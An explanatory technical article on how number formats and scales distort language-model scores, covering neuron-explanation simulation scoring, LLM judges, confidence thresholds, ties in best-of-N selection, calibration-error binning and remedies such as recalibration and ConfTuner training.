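OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain and simulate GPT-2's neurons, but most explanations scored poorly. Only about one neuron in 300 had an explanation that scored at least 0.8.

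### Negative activations

Setting negative activations to zero treats them as inactivity. This loses little information for GPT-2, because its neurons' activation function never goes below about −0.17. In most sparse autoencoders, feature activations can't be negative.

Many newer models, including the Llama family, have gated neurons, which multiply two values, so their activations can be strongly positive or strongly negative. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) examines one such neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B. Its weights suggest a connection with the word "again".

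The neuron's strongest positive activations, such as those on "door" and the end of "volcanoes", had no obvious pattern. When its activation was strongly negative, the next word was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The clearest pattern was in much smaller positive activations, which occur when both of the multiplied values are negative. For these, "again" was often the next word or a plausible one, for example after "once".

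OpenAI's procedure would probably miss both patterns. It would set the negative activations to zero, and because it scales activations relative to the strongest one, the small positive ones would become 0 or 1. Gerstner and Schütze chose this neuron as a demonstration, so it doesn't show how often the procedure misses such patterns.

### Weak activations

Rescaling to the maximum also makes every number depend on the single text with the highest activation. If the software found another text on which the imaginary neuron reached 30, the activation of 6.0 would drop from 10 to 2 on the scale, "Ottawa" from 5 to 1, and "snowy" from 1 to 0, although the neuron's response to those words hadn't changed. The more text the software searches, the more likely it is to find such an outlier.

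Much of a neuron's effect can come from its weaker activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, set neurons in ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, to zero one at a time and measured how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each image. On average, the 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones.

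*Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports a similar pattern in language models, where different concepts activate the same neuron in different ranges of strength, with little overlap. A scale with eleven whole numbers could merge two of these ranges if both are far below the maximum.

Autoencoder features may lose less. EleutherAI found that their weak activations tend to be less related to what the feature represents and are harder for models to score. But explanations based only on the strongest examples did worse than those based on examples from the whole range, so the weak activations do carry some information about the feature.

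### What correlation forgives

Suppose the real activations of five tokens are 0, 0, 1, 4 and 10. The table gives the correlation and a second measure for several sets of predictions. The second measure is 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the average size of the real activations. A perfect prediction scores 1 on both.

| Predictions | What went wrong | Correlation | Second measure |
|---|---|---:|---:|
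| 0, 0, 2, 8, 20 | Everything doubled | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 3, 3, 4, 7, 13 | Everything 3 too high | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | Weaker activations missed | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 0, 0, 1, 4, 1 | 10 read as 1 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 0, 0, 1, 4, 0 | 11 replaced by 0 | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The first two rows would need a scale that goes above 10. In the last row, leaving the 11 in place would have given a correlation of 0.999, so the rule for handling numbers outside the range lowered the correlation far more than the simulator's small mistake did.

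The doubled and shifted predictions score 1 because correlation ignores a positive multiplier or a constant shift. Chen writes this rule for real activations *a* and predictions *â*, with any positive α and any β:

$$r(a,\ \alpha\hat a+\beta)=r(a,\hat a)$$

A scale from 0 to 100 therefore gives the same score as one from 0 to 10 if the simulator multiplies its predictions by ten. Misreading 0 as "inactive" on a −5 to +5 scale raises toxicity ratings, but it would not lower the score here if the simulator did it consistently.

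Correlation doesn't change when all the predictions are rescaled linearly, but it can fall when they are distorted nonlinearly or bunched together. Chen gives the example of real activations of 0, 1 and 2 with predictions of 0, 1 and 4, which put the tokens in the right order but have a correlation of 0.96.

Correlation also gives a lot of weight to the strongest activations. Suppose that, across 100 tokens, a neuron has an activation of 10 on one token, 2 on ten others, and 0 on the rest. A simulator that predicts only the strongest activation misses ten of the eleven tokens on which the neuron fires, but still scores 0.85. OpenAI takes a score of at least 0.8 to mean only that the explanation accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour.

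The original method also includes a step called calibration, which fits a straight line to convert predictions from the 0 to 10 scale into the neuron's own units and has nothing to do with stated probabilities. As Chen points out, this conversion can't change the correlation as long as the line slopes upwards.

Calibration fully corrects the doubled predictions by halving them, but it can't separate tokens that have the same prediction. For the predictions 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, the best-fitting line leaves 10 unchanged and turns 0 into 1.25, so the tokens with real activations of 0, 0, 1 and 4 all get 1.25.

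### Two, four and ten levels

The number of levels can affect the score, because fewer levels may force different predictions together. Chen tested this with Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of options instead of writing text. Each level had a written definition. The two-level version asked only whether a token was the described thing, while the ten-level version ran from 0 for no connection to 9 for the strongest possible instance. (The service allows at most ten options, so the original eleven levels weren't possible.)

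| Levels | Simulation score, 400 GPT-2 XL neurons | Simulation score, 49 autoencoder features |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.179 | 0.502 |
| 4 | 0.191 | 0.497 |
| 10 | 0.197 | 0.476 |

More levels helped slightly with neurons, and ten levels did better than two for 258 of the 400 neurons. The order was reversed for features, but that evidence is weaker because the difference between four and ten levels was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The texts in that test were also stitched together from snippets with the strongest activation in the middle, and a rule that always predicted activity there scored 0.496 without using any explanation of the feature.

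The differences are probably small because Chen used the expected level as the prediction. Even with two levels, a 30% probability of "the described thing" gives a prediction of 0.3, and an 80% probability gives 0.8. A simulator that could answer only 0 or 1 might lose much more accuracy.

Other changes to the question had larger effects. Removing the token's text from the question, leaving Jev only its position, lowered the feature scores by about 0.16. Replacing the ten written levels with bare numerals, and defining them elsewhere in the prompt, lowered the score only from 0.476 to 0.463. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.125 on the neurons with OpenAI's original format, but only 0.068 when it answered a separate ten-level question for each token. Several things changed between those two formats, so the number of levels may have contributed little to the drop.

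The number of levels rarely changed a conclusion. On one set of texts, explanations by GPT-4o-mini outscored those by GPT-3.5 Turbo by 0.098 with two levels and by 0.079 with ten. One borderline result did change. By rank correlation, Jev was significantly worse than GPT-4's published simulator with four levels, but not quite significantly worse with ten (p = 0.051).

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that changes only the sign or only the decimals in this task. Decimals probably matter little when the program uses expected scores, because those already fall between whole numbers. They could matter more when the simulator writes out its numbers, as in van der Ben and colleagues' prompt with 3.5 and 8.2. A signed scale would matter mainly for gated neurons, and only if the texts and the explanation also covered their negative activations.

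### Putting the prediction into the network

Ablation scoring tests whether predictions are good enough to replace the neuron's real activations. The researcher substitutes the predictions and measures how closely the network's output matches the original.

In ablation scoring, predictions twice as large as the real activations double the neuron's contribution to later layers, even though the correlation is perfect. Calibration is therefore essential for ablation scoring, although it doesn't affect the simulation score. Calibration can also assign nonzero activations to inactive tokens, as in the earlier example, where two inactive tokens received 1.25.

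Oikarinen and Weng calculate a neuron's predicted strength instead of asking a model for it. They describe the neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. A second model estimates the probability that each concept appears in an image, and the software multiplies each probability by its concept's weight and adds the results. For an image with probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, these three terms add up to about 3.0.

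The weights come from fitting the neuron's real activations, so the predictions start at roughly the right size. Ablation scores were more than three times as high as with earlier explanation methods. Part of that gain may come from using several concepts instead of one, so the gain doesn't show how much avoiding a numerical scale helps.

Another kind of intervention needs no predicted numbers. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) describes a test for a neuron that supposedly represents years. The researcher prompts the model for the year after a given one, then replaces the neuron's activation with its value from a different prompt. If the neuron represents the year, the answer should change to match the other prompt. The simulation score can't test this, because a neuron can fire on years without affecting what the model writes about them.

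### Yes-or-no tests

Researchers can also avoid numerical predictions by asking yes-or-no questions. In detection, a model reads an explanation and several texts, and identifies which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in each text are marked, and the model decides whether they are the ones the explanation describes.

EleutherAI tested each explanation on 50 activating texts, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 random texts that didn't activate the feature. At July 2024 prices, scoring a million features with GPT-4o mini cost an estimated $125 with either of the two tests and $4,700 with simulation. The average accuracy of the two tests had a correlation of 0.61 with the simulation score, so the tests and simulation measure related but not identical things.

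These tests don't measure whether an explanation predicts how strongly a feature fires. An explanation that covers every activating text could score well even if it can't distinguish the weakest activations from the strongest. Random texts also rarely reveal that an explanation is too broad. If a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the explanation "the word stop" is too broad, but few random texts will contain "stop" in another context. EleutherAI notes that simulation has the same weakness.

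Another problem with fuzzing is that models largely failed to recognise wrongly marked texts in EleutherAI's experiments, even though the wrong marks were on randomly chosen tokens.

Thresholds also make yes-or-no answers depend on numbers. When Chen had Jev do a fuzzing test and counted any probability above 0.5 as a yes, Jev had a balanced accuracy of 0.797 (the average of its accuracies on correctly and wrongly marked texts, where chance is 0.5). Its AUROC was 0.949, which means it nearly always gave a correctly marked text a higher probability than a wrongly marked one, so the cut-off of 0.5 was probably in the wrong place.

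### Influences larger than the number format

The choice of texts can change a simulation score far more than the number of levels did in Chen's test. Van der Ben and colleagues kept the number format fixed and varied other parts of the test. For features of Pythia-160M, the random draw of example texts accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, while the type of autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. Average scores ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four collections of text, while Chen's scores differed by about 0.02 between two and ten levels.

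The next table shows how consistently Pythia-160M's features scored when one thing changed. The figures are intraclass correlations.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random draw of texts | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Model that wrote the explanation | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

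Simulation and detection were steady when only the wording changed, but neither was reliable across random draws. Some of the variation between collections may be real, since a feature for computer code has little to respond to in Wikipedia text. But this can't explain the differences between draws from the same collection.

Chen found much higher reliability, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between 49 features' scores on two different sets of texts, compared with near zero in the table. Chen kept each feature's explanation fixed, while a new draw in the other study could probably also change the explanation. The studies also used different autoencoders and simulators, so it's unclear which difference matters most.

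Depending on how researchers select the texts, a prediction method can score highly without using any explanation. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, stores 17-token snippets cut around the strongest activation. In Chen's sample of 500 features, 91.3% of the activating snippets had their peak on the middle token. A rule that predicts 1 for the middle token and 0 for all others had an average simulation score of 0.732. Jev read the explanations but scored only 0.478 on the stored snippets for the 49 features for which Chen also collected new texts.

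In OpenAI's published data, each neuron's file lists the five most strongly activating texts first. Predicting 1 for every token in those five texts and 0 for the rest scored 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulator. GPT-4 didn't have access to this order, but the comparison shows that 0.160 is a low score for these texts.

Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests use two different activation cut-offs, so the number of marks hints at whether a text is marked correctly. In correctly marked texts, the software marks tokens with at least 30% of the strongest activation. In wrongly marked texts, it sets the number of marks by counting every token with any activation. Wrongly marked texts therefore had 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 for correctly marked ones. A rule that only counted marks, given the number used on the wrong texts, had a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for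 the language models. On a new set of features, a rule without that information still reached 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the models.

The models don't seem to have relied on the number of marks. When Chen matched the marks in both kinds of text, Llama-3.1-70B's score changed by only 0.001. Chen therefore concludes only that the level of a score indicates little about the explanation, not that published rankings of features or autoencoders are wrong.

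Cutting the texts at random positions removes the clue in the simulation test. On these texts, the middle-token rule scored 0.003. Jev scored 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with explanations of other features, so most of its score came from reading the explanation.

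## Which oversight decisions the distortion changes

How much distortion is acceptable depends on what people do with the number. If every predicted activation is too high by the same amount, the simulation score stays the same, but the same kind of error in toxicity scores may lead a website to hide thousands of harmless comments.

### Thresholds

Suppose a system shows users an answer if the model's stated confidence is at least 95, and otherwise sends it to a reviewer. In Dai and Wang's baseline, GPT-5.2 wrote exactly 95 for 42.1% of questions. Changing the rule from "at least 95" to "above 95" would send another 42.1% of answers to reviewers. If the reviewers only have time for another 10%, no cut-off will send them that many.

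On the 1,000 MMLU questions, GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95 for 408 answers, and 89% of those were right. A stricter rule that sent these answers to review would catch about 45 more mistakes, or 30% of all the model's mistakes, but reviewers would also have to read about 363 correct answers. The same cut-off also lets through different error rates on different tasks, since 11% of answers with a confidence of 95 were wrong on MMLU, 15% on GSM8K and 19% on TruthfulQA.

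A cut-off chosen for one scale can fail badly on another. In the toxicity experiment by Jo and colleagues, changing one element of the scale moved 29% to 40% of comments to a different category. Some of these changes cancel out in the totals, so a website could hide different comments even if the number hidden stayed the same.

When the changes mostly go in one direction, they produce either false alarms or misses. In a hypothetical example, a website hides comments with a normalized toxicity above 0.67 and switches from a 0 to 10 scale to a −5 to +5 scale, but the judge treats 0 as "not toxic" on both.

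| Comments | Number | Normalized, 0 to 10 | Normalized, −5 to +5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmless | 600 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Mildly rude | 250 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Abusive | 150 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

After the switch, the website hides 400 comments instead of 150, and the extra 250 are false alarms. Raising the cut-off to 0.83 would correct this. But if the website later went back to the 0 to 10 scale and kept that cut-off, it would miss all 150 abusive comments.

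The real shift was similar in size. At the rates Jo and colleagues measured on scales with decimals, a website that checks 10,000 comments a day would go from hiding between 1,200 and 2,200 of them to hiding about 5,000. Real judges treat zero inconsistently, so no formula can convert the old cut-off exactly.

A small average error doesn't guarantee that a threshold works. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) used workers' ratings of AI responses to tasks from occupations they had experience in. The scale had nine points, and a 7 meant the response was just good enough to use without edits. The workers gave 61.1% of the 4,501 test responses a 7 or higher. Across 33 combinations of judge and method, the share of responses given a 7 or higher ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%.

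The judge with the smallest average bias was GPT-OSS-120B, which scored responses 0.12 points higher than the workers did. It still accepted 78.4% of them, because its scores were bunched more closely around the cut-off than the workers' scores. For example, workers might give five responses 9, 8, 7, 5 and 5, while a judge gives them 7, 7, 7, 7 and 6. Both average 6.8, but the workers accept three responses and the judge accepts four.

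Some of this gap may come from the workers' ratings, because each response had only one, and single ratings vary more than an average of several. The study also used the same scale throughout, so it measures differences between judges and prompts, not the effect of number formats. But it does show that developers should check a judge's acceptance rate directly. Lyu and Thompson repeatedly chose a judge using half of the tasks and tested it on the other half. Choosing by smallest average bias always selected GPT-OSS-120B, whose acceptance rate was off by 17.3 percentage points. Choosing by how well the judge ordered responses gave an average error of 10.5 points, and choosing by acceptance rate gave 5.8.

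### Choosing the best response

Selection depends only on the order of the scores, so adding the same amount to all of them doesn't change the result. Ties are harmful because the software then has to pick at random.

Gondara and colleagues traced this problem from the judge's scores to the models trained on the selected data. Several models answered 4,000 prompts, producing 15,406 responses, at most four per prompt. Three judges scored the responses in five formats: accept or reject, a 1 to 5 rating, a 0 to 100 rating, a comparison with one fixed response to the same prompt, and a tournament that compared every response with every other.

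The table covers the three formats that don't use comparisons. The tie rates are for all three judges, and the other figures are for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The reference scores come from GPT-4, not human raters.

| Format | Prompts with a tied top score | Selected response is a reference favourite | Kendall's tau-a | Kendall's tau-b |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accept or reject | 77–78% | 50.5% | 0.222 | 0.548 |
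| 1 to 5 | 60–66% | 58.2% | 0.344 | 0.527 |
| 0 to 100 | 40–47% | 60.7% | 0.384 | 0.515 |

Choosing at random would find a reference favourite 35.7% of the time. The 0 to 100 scale did best, but a five-point scale gave most of the same gain over accept or reject.

The comparison formats avoid numerical ratings, but some judges favour responses based on where they appear. When asked to compare a response with itself, Nemotron called it a tie only 42.3% of the time and usually preferred the copy shown first. In tournaments with four responses, it selected the first-listed one 67.5% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

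### Why tau-b hides ties

The last two columns of the table rank the formats in opposite orders. Both versions of Kendall's tau count the pairs that the judge and the reference put in the same order (*C*) and subtract the pairs they put in opposite orders (*D*). They differ in what they divide by:

$$\tau_a=\frac{C-D}{n},\qquad \tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(n-t_{\text{judge}})(n-t_{\text{reference}})}}$$

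Here *n* is the number of pairs, and each *t* is the number of pairs tied in that set of scores. Gondara and colleagues give an example in which the reference ranks three responses a, b, c. A judge accepts a and b and rejects c. It orders two of the three pairs correctly and ties the other, so tau-a is 2/3, or 0.67. Tau-b divides 2 by the square root of 2 × 3 instead of by 3, which gives 0.82.

The higher figure, tau-b, is misleading for selection because the software will choose the best response only half the time. Tau-b reduces the penalty for ties, while tau-a scores a tied pair as zero, which is the average result of breaking the tie at random. Tau-b can still be useful for measuring how well a judge orders the pairs it does distinguish. For a developer who needs one winner, tau-a or a count of how often the judge selects the best response is a better measure.

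### Different training data, similar models

Gondara and colleagues then used DeepSeek's scores to select training data. They kept the highest-scoring response to each prompt and then the best 10%, 25% or 50% of those, breaking ties at random. They compared the five formats with random selection and with choosing the longest responses. They trained 66 small models: three for each combination of selection method and percentage, and three on all the data.

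Changing the format greatly changed which data was selected. At the strictest cutoff, the sets selected under two different formats had an average overlap of 0.02 (the number of examples in both sets divided by the number in at least one). At that overlap, two sets of 400 examples would share about 16, compared with about 10 if both were selected at random.

Ties explain part of this. When DeepSeek could only accept or reject, it accepted about half of the responses. Each prompt had at most four responses, so at least 1,800 prompts must have had an accepted one. Those prompts all tied for 400 places, so the selection was mostly random. At the 50% cut, where chance matters less, the overlap rose to 0.15, about twice what random selection would produce.

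The different formats nevertheless produced trained models that were hard to tell apart. Four other judges compared the models' answers to 300 new prompts with strong reference answers, counting a win as 1, a loss as 0 and anything else as 0.5. At the 50% cut, models trained on data selected with the 1 to 5 scale scored 0.054 to 0.110 higher than models trained on random data, depending on the judge. The 0 to 100 scale and the comparison with a fixed response also beat random selection under all four judges, but no format beat another under more than one judge.

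The formats may still differ in quality. The experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 0.03 to 0.05, and the accept-or-reject format did worse than the 1 to 5 scale in all 12 combinations of judge and cut, though these results aren't independent because the four judges assessed the same models. Gondara and colleagues suggest that many different selections were good enough to beat random data. If so, choosing randomly among accepted responses does little harm in training, where no single example matters much.

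Ties matter more when the selected response goes straight to a user. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 choose the best of four responses to each of 5,000 prompts by scoring them from 0 to 100. The judge used only about 20 values and gave 67% of pairs the same score. Selection by score achieved only 21.0% of the possible improvement over a random choice:

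$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{quality of selected}-\text{quality of random}}{\text{quality of best}-\text{quality of random}}$$

The correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47, which many developers would accept. Most of it came from differences between prompts. Some prompts led to poor responses from every model, and the judge scored those responses low. That doesn't help in choosing between four responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the correlation was only 0.27.

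GPT-5 could often tell the tied responses apart. Landesberg took 3,662 pairs that GPT-5 had tied but the reference had not, and asked GPT-5 directly which response was better. It chose one in 97.9% of cases, with an accuracy of 78.5%. Ties were probably more common than they would be in many applications, because two of the four responses came from the same model with the same instructions.

### Calibration reports

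Clustering makes expected calibration error depend heavily on where the confidence bins begin and end. Suppose a model states 90% confidence on 50 questions and gets 48 right, then states 100% on another 50 and gets 45 right. It is underconfident by 6 percentage points on the first group and overconfident by 10 on the second.

If both groups fall in one bin, average confidence is 0.95 and accuracy is 0.93, so the error is 0.02. In separate bins, the two gaps can't cancel, and the error is 0.08. Even with ten bins, the result depends on whether the software puts a confidence of exactly 0.90 in the bin below or the bin above. Half the answers here fall on a boundary, but few would if the model's confidence were spread evenly.

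Results from Dai and Wang for MMLU show how much the number of bins can matter:

| Model | Scale | 10 bins | 15 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 0–100 | 0.082 | 0.095 | 0.102 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–20 | 0.051 | 0.054 | 0.058 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0–100 | 0.115 | 0.132 | 0.145 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 0–20 | 0.082 | 0.085 | 0.089 |

For LLaMA-4-Maverick on the 0 to 100 scale, going from 10 bins to 20 raised the error by 26%, although no reply changed. Splitting every bin in half can never lower the error, but it can raise it by stopping some gaps from cancelling. The 0 to 20 scale had the lowest error with every number of bins, but its advantage for LLaMA-4-Maverick grew from 0.033 with 10 bins to 0.056 with 20.

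Bins with equal numbers of answers don't solve the problem. GPT-5.2 gave 408 of its 1,000 MMLU answers a confidence of 95, so at least three of ten such bins would contain only those answers, and the software would have to divide identical replies between bins arbitrarily. Reporting the accuracy at each common value would be more informative. Three values cover 83.2% of GPT-5.2's MMLU answers.

### Comparisons between studies and over time

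A change of scale can look like a change in the model. Suppose a developer tracks GPT-5-mini on Arena-Hard and switches from a 0–5 scale to a 0–10 scale between two reports. Based on the scores from Kim and colleagues, the reported score would fall 4.1 points even if the model had not changed, and it would still fall if a new version were 3 points better.

Comparing two models is safer if the same judge scores both on the same scale, because a shift that affects both equally cancels out. Published studies often can't be compared this way. Jo and colleagues found that between 8% and 52% of the same comments fell in the high-toxicity category, depending on the scale. One study could therefore describe a website as mostly civil while another found that half of its comments were highly toxic.

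Differences in judge and prompt add to the problem. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared pairs of judge designs, which could differ in all three respects, the average toxicity rating differed by 0.22 points on a 1 to 7 scale. The largest difference was 1.08 points, or 18% of the range.

Replacing the judge can have a larger effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared twelve judges with human graders on essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which are scored from 0 to 1000. On average, Llama-3.3-70B scored the essays 30 points higher than people did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. Switching from Llama to Claude would therefore lower the average score by 219 points with no change in the essays, and a correlation with human scores wouldn't reveal the shift.

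Even improving the judge can make the models it scores look worse. Lyu and Thompson had a judge score responses one at a time, then gave it examples and had it score several responses together. The share of pairs it ordered correctly rose from 59.6% to 65.8%, with ties counted as half. But its scores went from an average of 1.21 points above the workers' ratings to 0.65 below them. Anyone tracking the average score would see it drop by almost 2 points on a nine-point scale.

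### When small average errors are reassuring

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found an average bias of 0.11 points, which is good news for a researcher measuring the average sentiment or toxicity of a large collection of texts. But averaging doesn't remove an error that shifts every text's score in the same direction, so the researcher still needs to use the same scale and judge when comparing collections.

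Judges may also be better than the alternatives. Their average bias for toxicity was 0.16 points, compared with 0.82 for Perspective API and 1.03 for Detoxify, another automatic classifier. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Perspective API, which estimates the probability that people will find a comment toxic, not how toxic it is.

The error per text exceeded half a point in 83% of the toxicity designs but only 3% of the sentiment designs. How many decisions about single comments this changes depends on how many comments deserve a score near the cut-off. With a cut-off of 5 out of 7, an error of half a point rarely matters if nearly every comment deserves a 1 or a 7, but if many deserve between 4.5 and 5.5, it could hide or release a large share of them. A website can estimate its risk by counting how many of its scores fall within half a point of the cut-off.

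The average score is least useful when the aim is to find something rare. If one reply in 10,000 contains dangerous instructions and the judge scores it just below the cut-off, the average barely changes, but the system misses the only dangerous reply.

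## What reduces the distortion

The cheapest remedies change only the prompt. Others correct the scores afterwards, train the model, read its internal activations, or avoid numbers altogether.

### Defining the scale in the prompt

Kim and colleagues tried two additions to their judging prompt, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. One listed every allowed score, such as 6.2, 6.3 and so on up to 7.2. The other defined the scale, with the maximum for a fully correct answer, the minimum for a completely incorrect one and the scores in between for partially correct answers. The table shows how many scores differed by more than 10 points out of 100 from the score on the 0 to 5 scale. The last column shows how often the judge gave the maximum when the prompt defined the scale.

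| Benchmark | Scale | Original prompt | List of scores | Defined scale | Maximum scores |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH-500 | 6.2–7.2 | 64.8% | 25.4% | 3.2% | 95.4% |
| Arena-Hard | 6.2–7.2 | 97.1% | 93.7% | 71.6% | 24.2% |
| Average of six | 6.2–7.2 | 82.6% | 62.7% | 32.4% | 59.7% |
| MATH-500 | 0.74–1.48 | 8.8% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 97.0% |
| Arena-Hard | 0.74–1.48 | 28.8% | 24.6% | 14.1% | 63.3% |
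| Average of six | 0.74–1.48 | 23.2% | 18.9% | 15.0% | 73.7% |

A list shows that 7.2 is available, but not which answers deserve it. Defining the scale solves that problem in mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. But Arena-Hard's requests are open-ended, and a judge can nearly always find something to improve in an essay or a piece of advice. GPT-5-mini rated few of those answers perfect, and a score of 7.0 on the 6.2 to 7.2 scale still normalizes to only 80. A milder description of the top score, such as "no significant faults", might work better for open-ended tasks, but Kim and colleagues didn't test one.

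Agreement with the 0 to 5 scale can't show whether the definition corrects the scores or simply raises them. GPT-5-mini gave 78.9% of all answers full marks on that scale, so a judge that always gave the maximum, without reading the answers, would disagree with those scores on at most 21.1% of answers. GPT-5-mini itself did worse with the defined 6.2 to 7.2 scale, disagreeing with its 0 to 5 scores on about 37% of answers (counting every answer equally, not every benchmark).

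Two results suggest that the definition does more than inflate scores. On Arena-Hard with the 0.74 to 1.48 scale, the judge gave the maximum less often with the definition (63.3%) than with the list (71.7%), but its scores agreed better with those on the 0 to 5 scale. On AIME, it gave the maximum to 70% or 71% of answers on every scale tested with the definition, close to the average of 70.7 on the 0 to 5 scale. That share should have been higher if many wrong answers had received the maximum. Comparing the scores of correct and incorrect answers would be a better test, but Kim and colleagues don't report that comparison for the new prompts.

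The large improvement on MATH-500 is also less certain than it looks. If 95.4% of answers got the maximum and only 3.2% disagreed, at least 92% must have scored 90 or more on the 0 to 5 scale. That fits the benchmark average of 97.8 from the comparison of eight models much better than the conflicting average of 86.5 from the main experiment. The figures for the original and new prompts may therefore come from different sets of answers.

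### Rubrics and more reasoning

More detailed criteria didn't make scores less dependent on the scale. Jo and colleagues added rubrics that divided each quality into parts. For film reviews, the model rated the reviewer's evaluation of the film, the emotional tone, the strength of the language and whether the reviewer recommended the film, then gave an overall score. The rubrics changed the average effect of changing the scale by at most 0.007, whichever element of the scale changed. The share of texts that changed category rose slightly for sentiment and political leaning and fell slightly for toxicity.

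This is consistent with the benefit of defining the scale, because Jo and colleagues' basic prompt already defined it, while Kim and colleagues' original prompt gave only its limits.

More reasoning reduced the distortion slightly. Jo and colleagues ran three open models at three levels of reasoning effort. From the lowest level to the highest, the average movement in normalized scores fell by 0.016 for changes in sign, 0.009 for changes in the use of decimals and 0.006 for changes in the length of the scale. The share of texts that changed category fell by 2.6 percentage points for sign and 1.1 for decimals, but didn't change for length. One model, Qwen3.8 27B, got worse when the length changed, with its share rising from 19.1% to 22.0%. These gains are too small to justify the extra computation on their own.

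### Correcting scores after the answer

Recalibration uses labelled examples to correct the model's numbers without changing the prompt. For stated confidence, the labels record whether each answer was correct. The developer fits a curve that converts stated confidence into the accuracy observed at that level, then uses it to adjust the confidence stated for new answers.

A straight line is the simplest choice, but it can produce values below 0 or above 1. A logistic curve is S-shaped and stays between those limits. Isotonic regression fits a step function that can never go down as confidence rises. In this invented example, a model gives each of four confidence values to 100 answers:

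| Stated confidence | Correct answers | Line | Logistic curve | Step function |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 70 | 40 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 90 | 70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 95 | 82 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 78 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

The average gap between confidence and accuracy falls from 0.21 to about 0.03 with the line or the logistic curve, and to 0.01 with the step function. A fair test would use different answers from those used to fit the curve.

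Recalibration can't separate tied answers. All 100 answers with a confidence of 90 get the same new value, although 30 of them are wrong. The step function also creates a new tie between answers at 95 and 100, because accuracy was lower at 100 than at 95 and the function can't decrease.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) recalibrated models' token probabilities on four-option questions, instead of recalibrating stated numbers. They used temperature scaling, which divides the values each model converts into probabilities by a constant. They chose the constant that gave the lowest calibration error on 1,000 questions and used another 1,000 for the main experiments.

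With two options, temperature scaling always preserves the order of the confidence values, and therefore the AUROC. With four options it can change the order, although Kumaran and colleagues state that it doesn't. Suppose a model gives the options of one question probabilities of 0.50, 0.48, 0.01 and 0.01, and those of another 0.46, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.18. Dividing the logits by 0.5 changes the top probabilities to 0.52 and 0.69, which reverses their order. Applying a rising line or logistic curve to stated confidence always preserves the order.

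A developer who fits a curve from a model's stated confidence to its measured accuracy has to fit it again after changing the scale or the model, because the same stated confidence may then go with a different accuracy. Accuracy at a given confidence also depends on the type of question. GPT-5.2's answers at 95% confidence were right more often on MMLU than on TruthfulQA. Fitting a curve can also correct a judge model's ratings if people have rated some of the same texts.

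### Averaging several scores

Averaging several runs reduces random variation, but it can't remove an error that every run shares. As a baseline, *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) prompted each of three small models three times and averaged its stated confidence. Across the models and five sets of questions, the average calibration error fell only from 0.365 to 0.351, while the time needed to produce the answers rose from one minute to ten.

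Averaging scores from different scales could cancel errors that go in opposite directions, but it could also add error from a bad scale. If a harmless comment gets a normalized toxicity of 0 on a 0 to 10 scale and 0.50 on a −5 to +5 scale, the average is 0.25, which is worse than using the first scale alone. Jo and colleagues scored every text on sixteen scales, but they don't report whether averaging the scores brought them closer to human labels. They recommend using a second scale to check a study's conclusions, which is a better use of the extra scores until there is direct evidence for averaging.

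### Training the model to state its confidence

Developers can train a model to state better probabilities instead of correcting its numbers afterwards. This requires a penalty called a proper scoring rule, whose expected value is lowest when the stated probability equals the true one. One example is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect).

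Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being correct. The Brier score squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.70 and 0.30 for stating 1, which favors the honest number. Without the squaring, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for stating 0.70 and 0.30 for stating 1, and the model would learn to claim certainty.

ConfTuner, the method that Li and colleagues developed, adapts the Brier score to confidence that a model writes as text. The model answers a question, and the software reads the probability *q_i* that it would write each confidence value *i* from 0 to *N*. The penalty is the average of the Brier scores for all these values, weighted by their probabilities:

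$$\text{penalty}=\sum_{i=0}^{N}q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{N}\right)^2$$

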